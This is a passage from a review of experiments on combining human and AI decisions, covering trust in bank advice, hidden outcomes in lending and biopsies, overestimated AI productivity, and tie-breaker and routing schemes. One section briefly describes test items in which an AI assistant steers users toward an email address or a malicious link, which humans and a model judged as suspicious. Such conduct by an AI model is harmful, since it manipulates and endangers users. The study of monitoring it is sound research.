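A banker who passed on the AI's advice unchanged would do even better, since customers who followed 79% of it would be right 70% of the time. But Yang and colleagues told customers in the combined group that the banker always made the final recommendation, so their results do not show whether a banker who only delivered the AI's advice would be as persuasive.

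The same reassurance is harmful when advice is poor. If fewer than half of the recommendations were right, following them more often would make decisions worse. Yang and colleagues warn that a person's involvement may encourage such over-reliance, and recommend that firms keep checking the quality of combined advice.

### People whom the decision is about

A bank customer can reject advice, but someone a city suspects of breaking its housing rules has to deal with the city's decision. That person may care less about being reassured by an advisor than about whether the decision is correct and the procedure is fair.

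Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this situation using a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts about what mattered to them in such a system. They then asked 223 people online to consider a scenario in which a city used either a fully automated system or one that combined a person with AI. The scenarios also differed in whether the model followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and in whether its data were public.

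Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity higher in the combined set-up than in the automated one, although the difference in integrity came from an unplanned analysis. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own.

People who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to consider the process fairer. A further analysis suggested that the combined set-up seemed fairer because people thought it more able and more honest. If so, expected accuracy and fairness overlap as explanations for people in this position. A wrong accusation is unfair to the person accused, so believing that the combination makes fewer mistakes is also a reason to think it fairer.

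The direction of this effect is uncertain, because participants who already considered the process fair may have rated the decision-maker more highly for that reason. Participants were also only imagining the situation, and none faced a fine. No scenario included a city official who decided without AI, so the study cannot show whether people would prefer the combination to a human deciding alone.

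Earlier experiments had found less support for combining human and AI decisions. Yurrita and colleagues cite two, including one of their own, in which people did not consider a combined set-up significantly fairer than an automated one. A person supervised every algorithmic decision in one experiment, and only those the AI was unsure about in the other. In a third experiment, by Nagtegaal, a person evaluated the AI's output before deciding, which could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks. For complex tasks, participants preferred the combination only if they could compare it directly with a human decision-maker.

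One possible explanation is that people see little value in a supervisor but more in somebody who makes the decision. However, the experiments differed in other ways, and none was designed to test this explanation.

The reasons people give for preferring human decision-makers also go beyond accuracy. According to research that Yurrita and colleagues review, people think humans can consider circumstances that are hard to measure, which could make decisions more accurate. They also think humans are easier to persuade. That is a good reason for someone who might be fined to want a human involved, but it could make decisions less accurate if officials give in to unfounded appeals.

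### Labels on advertising

A person's involvement does not always make a combination more attractive. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, had GPT-4 and ten professional writers from a consulting firm write short advertisements for five products and persuasive messages for five campaigns, such as one to encourage recycling. The texts came from four sources: a writer alone, GPT-4 alone, a writer who had seen GPT-4's draft, and GPT-4 given a writer's draft.

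The researchers then asked 1,203 people to rate the texts, showing each person texts from only one of the four methods. One group knew nothing about who had written the texts. A second group knew about the four methods but not which one had produced the texts they saw. A third group knew which method had produced them.

Without labels, people preferred the texts that GPT-4 had written alone or finished. People rated human writers' texts more highly when the texts were correctly labelled as human work. Labels made no such difference for texts by GPT-4 alone or for either kind of combination. Even with labels, people rated the texts that GPT-4 had written or finished at least as highly as the writers' own.

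Zhang and Gosline call this human favouritism, since the label raised ratings of human work but did not lower ratings of AI work. Belief in the writers' skill does not seem to explain it. The second group also knew that some of the texts came from top professionals, but rated the texts no more highly than people who knew nothing about the authors. This supports the idea that people value human involvement for its own sake, but the increase in ratings disappeared when the writer had used an AI draft.

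The savings bank's customers reacted differently, treating a banker who had used AI much like one who had not. People may value a text partly for the effort behind it and think a writer who started from an AI draft made less effort, whereas a banker can reassure a nervous investor with or without software. Yang and colleagues cite similar research in which people valued creative work less once they knew generative AI had contributed, possibly because they appreciate human effort.

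### How role and measure change the answer

The table compares the combined set-up with the algorithm alone in each study, according to what participants were doing and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Participants' role | Measure | Result for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* | Using advice | Expected accuracy | Higher |
| | | Use of the advice | No higher |
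| Kornowicz and Thommes | Using advice | Choice of method | Chosen over twice as often |
| | | Switching to the advice | No clear difference |
| Yang and colleagues, field | Bank customer | Following identical advice | 79% compared with 68% |
| Yang and colleagues, online | Investor | Expected accuracy | 76% compared with 69% |
| | | Following identical advice | 71% compared with 65% |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Person judged | Rated ability and integrity | Higher |
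| Zhang and Gosline | Rating advertisements | Effect of the label on ratings | None for either |

People favor the combination when they say what they expect or choose between methods. Part of the reason may be that these questions put the alternatives side by side. Participants in the online investment experiment rated all three advisors one after another, and Kornowicz and Thommes' participants chose from a list. When the same people used the advice, they had only one advisor. Nagtegaal's result for complex tasks fits this explanation, because the preference appeared only in a direct comparison.

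The person's role matters more when researchers observe behaviour. Kornowicz and Thommes' participants had the facts in front of them and had already given an answer, so they could rely on their own judgment. The expert was also remote from the advice. The bank's customers were deciding about an unfamiliar investment and got advice from somebody at their own bank, so they had more reason to want reassurance and a more obvious person to get it from. This could explain why only the customers clearly followed combined advice more, but Kornowicz and Thommes' estimate is uncertain, so the true effects may differ less than they appear to.

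People affected by a decision do not act on advice themselves, so researchers usually have to rely on their ratings. Their behaviour could still be informative if, for example, a city recorded whether they are less likely to appeal when an official has been involved. An appeal takes time and effort, so it is a more serious expression of dissatisfaction than a low rating.

The way researchers ask can also change the answers language models give. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson put similar questions to eight language models from 2024. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they saw past predictions from both and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm, even when it had been less accurate. The pattern had largely disappeared in newer models that the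 researchers tested in January 2026. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for asking people, and results from one generation may not apply to the next.

A better test is to tell people how accurate each set-up is and see whether their preference remains. The online investment experiment told participants that the set-ups were equally accurate, and they still followed the advice more when a banker was involved. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, people used the more accurate sources more, whatever their type. These results suggest that people taking advice value both accuracy and a person's involvement, and that many would accept an algorithm alone if they knew it was clearly more accurate. People who are being judged may be harder to convince with accuracy figures, because they also care about the integrity of whoever decides.

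## Whether users can see what the combination does to their results

If many people would accept an algorithm alone once they knew it was clearly more accurate, it matters whether those who work with one can find this out. Even a loan officer who uses the bank's model every day mostly learns how well they do with the model compared with working unaided, and much less about how well the model would do without them.

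### What the officer sees in 100 cases

Suppose the officer never learns which decisions were right. Of the 100 applications, the officer agrees with the model from the start on 69, adopts its answer on 14 and overrules it on 17. When they disagree, the officer picks the answer that seems more likely to be right, so each of the 14 switches feels like avoiding a mistake, and each of the 17 times the officer overrules the model feels like catching one of its errors.

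An officer who trusted all these choices would think that working alone would have led to 14 more errors, and that leaving the decisions to the model would have led to 17 more. The combination would seem to beat both, although it made 5 more errors than the model alone. An officer who was less certain, but thought each choice was more likely right than wrong, would also conclude that the combination had achieved synergy.

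Now suppose that the officer later learns every outcome. The table shows how each choice affects the number of correct decisions.

| The officer's choice | Cases | Compared with the officer alone | Compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the model's right answer | 12 | +12 | 0 |
| Adopts the model's wrong answer | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Rightly overrules the model | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Wrongly overrules the model | 11 | 0 | −11 |
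| Agrees from the start | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | +10 | −5 |

The two comparisons depend on entirely different cases. An officer judging whether the model helps will probably think of the 14 decisions it changed, and will correctly find a gain. The shortfall against the model comes from the 17 decisions it did not change. The 11 recommendations the officer wrongly rejected are easy to overlook because the officer would have made the same mistakes without a model. To see the shortfall, the officer needs a record of the rejected recommendations and a reason to go back and check whether they were right.

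### When the decision hides the outcome

Banks rarely learn every outcome, because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. Suppose that in 10 of the 17 cases where the officer overruled the model, the officer refused a loan the model recommended, and in the other 7 the officer made a loan the model recommended refusing. The officer was right about 4 of the 7 loans they made, but only 2 of the 10 they refused.

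| What the officer learns | Seems right to overrule | Seems wrong to overrule |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes, but trusts every choice | 17 | 0 |
| Outcomes of the loans granted | 4 | 3 |
| All outcomes | 6 | 11 |

When the loan officer overrules the model, they are wrong nearly twice as often as they are right. But 8 of the 11 mistakes are good borrowers whom the bank turned away, so an officer who sees only the loans granted would think their overrides were right slightly more often than wrong. More experience of the same kind would not correct this impression. Bail judges have the same problem with defendants they detain, and hiring managers with applicants they reject.

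In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan analyse mathematically how such one-sided evidence affects a person's trust in a machine. In their example, a doctor decides, with a machine's advice, whether each patient needs a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is more accurate than they are, and revises their belief as results come in. But only a biopsy shows whether the patient was ill, so the doctor learns nothing about the machine from patients who don't have one.

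Suppose that 10 in 100 patients are ill. The doctor judges 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones correctly. The machine is either better, with 90% correct in both groups, or worse, with 80%. The doctor orders a biopsy when a patient seems more likely than average to be ill. With these figures, the doctor follows the machine whenever they think it is probably more accurate than they are, and otherwise follows their own judgment.

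Suppose the machine is better and the doctor is following it. Among 100 patients, it recommends a biopsy for 9 of the 10 who are ill and 9 of the 90 who are healthy, so the doctor sees 9 correct alarms and 9 false ones. A correct alarm is only slightly more likely from the better machine (90% compared with 80%), so each one raises the odds that the machine is better by an eighth. A false alarm is half as likely from the better machine (10% compared with 20%), so each one halves those odds. The doctor soon loses confidence. Nobody checks the 81 healthy patients for whom the machine correctly advised against a biopsy, so the doctor misses evidence that would have more than made up for the false alarms.

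The doctor then goes back to their own judgment. They now order some biopsies that the machine advised against, so they also see it being right about healthy patients. Their confidence in the machine slowly recovers until they follow it again, see biopsy results only for the patients it flags, and lose confidence again. This cycle repeats forever, and in the long run the doctor in this example would follow the better machine for only about 13% of patients.

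The opposite mistake is possible when illness is common. Suppose that 70 in 100 patients are ill and the machine is the worse one. A doctor who follows it sees 56 correct alarms and 6 false ones, but never finds out about the 14 ill patients it missed. The doctor can become permanently convinced that the machine is better. With these accuracy figures, doctors endlessly doubt a better machine when up to about 40% of patients are ill, and can permanently trust a worse one when more than about 60% are.

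The doctor in this model does not dislike machines, so doctors who often overrule a machine are not necessarily averse to algorithms. In ESMT's press release, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends that people consider a machine's advice continually instead of selectively. That alone would not solve the problem, because a doctor who always followed the machine's advice would still see biopsy results only for the cases it flagged. According to the proofs in the paper's appendix, a doctor eventually learns the truth about the machine by deciding without it and comparing its advice with each biopsy result.

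The analysis assumes that the doctor learns nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy. A real doctor might notice how rarely the machine raises an alarm, or hear that a patient came back ill. The model therefore shows that honest, careful people can fail to learn whether they or the machine is better, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Whether people notice a better record

Even a complete record helps only if people take in what it shows. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, tested this with 138 people, many of whom worked in sales or accounting. Participants acted as a division's head of finance and forecast its sales growth. They received a forecast of 4.2% from an accountant and one of 5.9% from either another accountant or an AI system.

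Tables and graphs showed participants how accurate both sources had been. For some participants, the two were equally accurate. For others, the second source was much more accurate, with errors totaling 7.3 percentage points compared with the first accountant's 16.7. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, which source had performed better.

The better record raised the second source's rating by 0.46 points when that source was human and by 0.21 when it was an algorithm. Kotzian and colleagues conclude that people notice a human's superior performance more readily than an algorithm's. The evidence for this difference is weak because the result for the algorithm could be due to chance, the result for the human met only a lenient standard of significance (p < 0.1), and the researchers analysed the two groups separately without testing whether the effects differ. Participants' failure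 to notice much in either case is more striking, since one source's errors were less than half the size of the other's.

Participants' own forecasts were similar. When the two sources had equally good records, participants gave the second forecast an average weight of 29% if it came from a human and 27% if it came from an algorithm. When the second source had a much better record, these weights rose to only 40% and 30%. All these differences could be due to chance.

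A second experiment, with 204 people, used a larger difference in accuracy, and participants noticed it more. It is unclear whether people act on what they notice. In the first experiment, participants who thought the second source was better gave its forecast clearly more weight only if it was human. In the second experiment, the link between this belief and their forecasts was almost equally strong for humans and algorithms.

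Participants in Kotzian and colleagues' study did not give an algorithm's forecast clearly less weight than a human's. Kotzian and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found more aversion to algorithms because people had first made their own forecasts and were reluctant to abandon something they had worked on. Nobody in their study made a forecast from raw data, so the design avoids this "psychological ownership" but does not measure it. The idea fits Logg and colleagues' finding that fewer people choose an algorithm over their own estimate than over a stranger's. A loan officer who has spent an hour on a file may likewise be slow to see a wrong refusal as a loss caused by overruling the model.

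### How well people judge their accuracy

Several experiments have compared people's beliefs about their results with their actual results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had online participants make predictions about defendants and borrowers with the help of an algorithm's risk assessment. Participants could not effectively judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's, no matter how the researchers presented the advice.

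*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of people who used ChatGPT with the model GPT-4o. In the first, 246 people worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. They had to ask ChatGPT about each problem at least once but could submit any answer, and they did not learn which answers were right. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had solved, how many they would have solved without ChatGPT, and how many ChatGPT would have solved alone.

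In a second study, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 worked without it. The researchers promised participants a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

| Average number right, out of 20 | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| First study, people without ChatGPT | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| First study, people with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| First study, ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Second study, people without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 |
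| Second study, people with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 |

The actual score of 9.5 comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 people who solved the same problems unaided. In both studies, people with ChatGPT did better than people without it but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which is augmentation without synergy. They also overestimated their scores by almost 4 problems.

ChatGPT does not explain all of this overestimation, because people in the second study who worked without it overestimated their scores by just as much. The two errors cancel out when the groups are compared, so the gain from ChatGPT based on participants' estimates was 3.5 correct answers, close to the actual gain of 3.6. In the first study, where each person imagined their own score without ChatGPT, the estimated gain was 4.9 and the actual gain about 3.5. People therefore badly misjudged their own scores, but their estimates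 of how much the AI helped were about right in the second study and moderately too high in the first.

They also had some idea of how they compared with the AI. In the first study, they estimated that ChatGPT alone would get 17.7 right, more than the 16.5 they thought they had got with it. That average is too high, because the answers vary so much that some people must have entered numbers above 20. Among participants whose answers don't show this problem, the estimate for ChatGPT alone was only about 0.3 higher than the estimate for themselves. Still, unlike the loan officer in the example, these users did not think they had improved on ChatGPT.

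This may be because most participants rarely overruled ChatGPT. By their own descriptions, 59% relied heavily on its answers, often copying the question into the chat and accepting the reply. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent it more than one message per question. Someone who copies an answer has no reason to think they added anything, but also little basis for judging whether it is right. Participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Those who said they understood AI technology better were slightly worse at estimating their scores.

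Confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Sele and Chugunova's participants were more confident but less accurate when they could adjust an algorithm's estimates. People can also underestimate an algorithm's benefit. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's assessment far too little weight.

### How well people judge the time they save

An AI tool can save time without improving accuracy, or improve accuracy while slowing people down, so a user can be right about one benefit and wrong about the other. In the second ChatGPT study, people with the AI got more problems right but took about 52 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those without it, though part of the extra time went on an additional questionnaire.

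In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured errors in how people judge time, using three experiments with 2,691 people. Most people can finish the tasks within five minutes. Examples include adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how much time and effort tasks would take with and without help, which was randomly assigned to be either an AI chatbot or another person. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,001 people, including 307 of those who made predictions, to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot. Participants rated their effort on a 7-point scale.

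| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected the chatbot to save more than seven times as much time as it did, and the actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer. People predicted fairly well how long they would need by themselves, so the error came almost entirely from underestimating the time with AI. They may have thought of how fast a chatbot answers and forgotten the time they would spend writing or pasting their prompts (49 seconds on average) and dealing with the reply (38 seconds).

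The error about effort was smaller and came instead from overestimating the effort of doing the task without AI. People correctly predicted how little effort it would take with AI. The chatbot made the tasks feel easier, so someone who wants to save effort may have good reason to use it even if it saves no time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which reports a closely related experiment with 1,237 people, also found less effort but no difference in time.

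Using the chatbot did not correct people's expectations. In the third experiment, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did two without it, and then everyone could choose whether to use it for two more. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, while those who had started alone used it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. They knew how long the first tasks had taken with the chatbot, but they had not done the same tasks alone, so they could not compare the two.

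These results apply to small tasks, where typing a question takes up much of the time. The predicted and actual times are group averages, so they don't show how wrong any one person was. Before comparing times, Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone but only 2.3% from those with AI. The chatbot may therefore have slightly improved the quality of answers, which the times don't reflect. Neither this study nor the related one had an algorithm-only condition, so while they can show whether people overestimate augmentation, they can't show whether people recognise when the combination does worse than the AI alone.

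### Software developers who felt faster

People also misjudge time in skilled work that takes hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

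Developers forecast that AI would reduce the time per task by 24%. After the study, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who forecast reductions of 39% and 38% respectively, were further off than the developers.

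The developers reported the times themselves, so their own figures contradicted their impression. But each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, and could not observe how long it would have taken the other way. The difference appeared only in the average over many randomly assigned tasks. The trial had no algorithm-only condition either, and AI systems of early 2025 could not reliably have done this work alone.

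The tools have improved greatly since then. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up considerably.

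A belief that AI cuts task time by about 20% was therefore wrong in early 2025 but may have been right, or too modest, a year later. The developers could not have known from their impressions alone whether it was accurate. Their reluctance to work without AI also makes the error harder to correct, because people who never work unaided cannot compare their work with and without it to check their impressions.

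More recent self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even though it adds little to the project.

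The survey did not measure actual output, so it can't show how far off these answers are. Two details suggest some exaggeration. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it judged that both had overstated their gains.

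### Showing people the comparison they lack

Telling people how accurate they are does not necessarily improve their use of advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial that then showed participants the right answers and explained their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but those who had overestimated themselves used the advice only modestly better, at best.

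People who had underestimated themselves learned how good they really were, but afterwards they used the AI's advice less well and made more mistakes. The researchers think this may have made them feel superior to the AI. A loan officer who knows that she scored 70 out of 100 has little basis for deciding when to overrule the model unless she also knows that the model scored 85.

The bank could provide that comparison by recording the officer's first answer, the model's recommendation and the final decision for every application, then scoring all three. For the applicants it turns away, it would need to find out whether they would have repaid, for example by lending small sums to a random sample of those on whom the officer and the model disagreed. Some of these loans would default, but the bank would begin to find good borrowers like the 8 whom the officer wrongly turned away, and the officer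 would learn about mistakes they would not otherwise see.

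## Whether other arrangements of people and algorithms do better

Almost all the poor results so far come from the advisor set-up, in which an officer sees the model's recommendation and decides case by case whether to trust it. Most people do this badly, so the poor results may be due to the set-up rather than to combining human and AI decisions in general. Other arrangements avoid or reduce this problem. A second person can settle disagreements without knowing what the model recommended, a rule can send each case to either a person or the model, or the model can determine how many people examine a case. Few studies test whether any of these achieves synergy.

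### A second person who breaks ties

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement they call the hybrid confirmation tree. At the bank, an officer and the model would each judge an application without seeing the other's answer. If they agreed, their answer would stand. If they disagreed, a second officer would judge the application independently and make the final decision. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the model and two officers, but the bank needs the second officer only when the first two votes differ.

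The researchers simulated the tree with data from earlier experiments, in which people had judged the same cases with and without an AI's advice. The ten datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In two datasets, people diagnosed skin cancer, and in two others they diagnosed growths filmed during colonoscopies. In the other six, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, looked for fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers took every pair of people who had judged it unaided and worked out what the pair and the AI would have decided.

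The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets. The gain averaged 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27) and ranged from almost nothing for beer reviews to 6.6 points for fake hotel reviews.

Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations of the AI's answers, in 16 different versions. The tree did better than 11 of these versions, about as well as 2 and worse than 3. The three that did better than the tree were all from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so having a second person break a tie was little better than chance. The AI was right on about 87% of those reviews. The version that beat the tree by the most, 6 points, told people how accurate the AI was.

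### Why tie-breakers do better than people with advice

A person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in these cases, people who received its advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to give up and only has to judge the case, not the AI.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. In disagreements on these cases, people with advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers supported the right answer only 47% of the time, because people tend to find the same cases hard as the AI does. On the cases the AI got right, which were 77% of the total, the tree was about 10 points more accurate. At these rates, the tree would lose its overall advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

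Tie-breakers sided with the AI much more often than people with advice did, but were hardly better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, compared with 34% and 20% for people with advice. On the bell-curve measure used earlier for the loan officer, the gap is about 0.5 standard deviations for tie-breakers and 0.4 for people with advice.

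An organisation could go further in that direction by letting the AI decide alone. The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of them and wrong in 13. People given the AI's advice would get about 18 of the 34 right. The tree would get about 21 right, the same number as following the AI every time. These are rounded averages across very different tasks, but they suggest that much of the tree's gain over advice comes from using the AI more, not from synergy.

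Berger and colleagues also compared both arrangements with the AI alone in each dataset. The tree narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI and increased the lead where they did better.

### When the tree beats the AI alone

Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

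- The first person and the AI are both right: pa
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right: p(1 − a)p
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right: (1 − p)ap

Adding these gives the tree's accuracy:

p(2a + p − 2pa)

If officers are right 70% of the time and the model is right 85% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 0.70 × (1.70 + 0.70 − 1.19) = 0.847, just below the model's 0.85. The tree departs from the model's answer only when both officers independently disagree with it. In 1,000 applications, the officers would overrule the model correctly about 74 times (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.15) and wrongly about 77 times (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.85).

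The tree beats the model when two people who agree with each other are more likely to be right than the model is. In terms of odds, the condition is:

(p / (1 − p))² > a / (1 − a)

An officer's odds of being right are 70 to 30, or 2.33, which gives 5.44 when squared. This is just below the model's odds of 85 to 15, or 5.67. Officers would need to be right 70.4% of the time for their squared odds to equal the model's, or 81.3% of the time if the model were 95% accurate. The table shows the tree's accuracy for other combinations.

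| AI alone | Tree, people 70% right | Tree, people 80% right | Tree, people 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 86.4% | 93.6% |
| 85% | 84.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The tree can therefore achieve synergy even when each person is clearly less accurate than the AI, which is much harder to do with a single person who receives the AI's advice. Two people who are each right 80% of the time would improve the accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time by about 6 percentage points. But this gain comes partly from employing a second person, so a fair comparison would also consider what the bank could achieve by spending the same money on a better model.

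Real errors are not independent, so the formula is too optimistic. Tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, but these rates would have been equal if errors were independent. In the bank's test on 100 applications, the officer and the model were both right on 62, only the model on 23 and only the officer on 8. If a second officer broke these ties as well as the people in the datasets did, the tree would get about 16 of the 23 and 4 of the 8 right. Its total would be 82, which is 2 more than the officer with advice but 3 fewer than the model alone.

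Berger and colleagues also built a mathematical model to predict whether the tree or advice would be more accurate, and it was right in 37 of 41 comparisons. In this model, when the AI is much more accurate than people, those who readily accept its advice can be more accurate than the tree, even if they are poor at recognising the AI's mistakes. This is because the tree relies on a tie-breaker who is less accurate than the AI.

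### The cost of second opinions

The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases when experts diagnosed growths in colonoscopies, and in 49% for the fake hotel reviews. A bank that now has one officer per application would therefore need perhaps a third more officer time, but a clinic where two doctors already examine every case would save time.

The tree's performance depends heavily on who breaks ties. In five of the datasets, the same people had judged cases both with and without advice, so the researchers could divide them into three groups by accuracy. When one of the least accurate people judged first and one of the most accurate broke ties, the tree beat advice by 17 points. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate group, the tree did slightly worse than advice, whoever judged first. An organisation could therefore have junior staff judge every case and keep its few best people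 for the disagreements.

Nobody in these experiments knew they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor called in to settle a dispute will know the case is difficult and may take more care over it. The doctor may also learn from a colleague what the AI concluded, which would remove the independence the arrangement depends on. A trial with real tie-breakers would show whether the simulated gain also occurs in practice.

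### Sending each case to a person or the AI

Routing by confidence uses only one answer per case. If the AI's reported confidence is above a threshold set from past cases, a rule accepts the AI's answer; otherwise it uses a person's. No one has to evaluate advice, but the AI's confidence has to indicate which cases a person would judge better.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 1,586 questions from eight collections. Some involved fact-finding, comprehension of long stories, logic puzzles or graduate-level science. Others required judging, from conversations with an AI assistant or records of its work, whether it was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer and the average confidence it reported for that answer. They also took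 the majority answer from at least three people per question, drawn from a group of 420 online participants.

The researchers used 40% of the questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to measure accuracy. The participants' majority answers were right on 49.9% of these, the AI on 68.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%. The gain over the AI was 4 questions, 3 of them from the collection of fact-finding questions. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small difference, so the result is no real evidence of synergy.

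The AI was wrong and the participants were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Perfect routing would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, and the actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The AI was right and the participants were wrong on roughly another 28%, so a rule that sent too many questions to people would quickly have lost more than it gained. In practice, the rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of the questions.

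### Why confidence did not find the right cases

The AI's confidence was often similar for right and wrong answers. Even when low confidence did identify a difficult question, the question was usually difficult for people too. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and individual participants 28.4% of the time. So even when low confidence indicates that the AI may be wrong, a person won't necessarily do better.

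Confidence was least useful for detecting suspicious behaviour, where it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Routing could also have helped most here, because people and the AI made quite different mistakes. In one collection, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant that kept steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. A rule that used the type of threat might work better than one that used only confidence, but Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the questions afterwards and did not test such a rule.

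They tested two ways of helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In the first, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Participants improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

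Participants shown two candidate answers tended to favour the first and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. The help mostly brought them up to the AI's level on questions the AI could already answer. Using these improved answers in the routing rule again gave an overall accuracy of 69.3%.

In the second kind of help, the AI divided each question into about nine smaller ones, asked people only about those on which it was unsure, and then combined the answers. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate facts, but failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an assistant gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the task into questions about weeds, plants and cats, so nobody had to consider whether the assistant was suspicious.

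These participants were not experts, and a specialist might answer many questions that a general model gets wrong. But GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best current models, and the 8.9% would probably shrink with one of those models unless the participants were also more expert.

### Letting people decide what to delegate

A person can also decide which cases to give to an AI. In *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026), 240 online participants each saw the age, education, occupation and working hours of 12 people. For each person, they chose whether to predict if that person earned more than $50,000 a year or delegate the prediction to an AI. They never saw the AI's answers, so those could not influence their own. They later made all 12 predictions themselves, which allowed the researchers to score the cases they had kept.

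Before starting, participants rated their own and the AI's general ability at the task. For each case, they then rated how well suited they and the AI were to it. One of the four groups of 60 saw no charts. The others saw charts of how income varied with the four facts, charts of how the AI's accuracy varied with them, or both.

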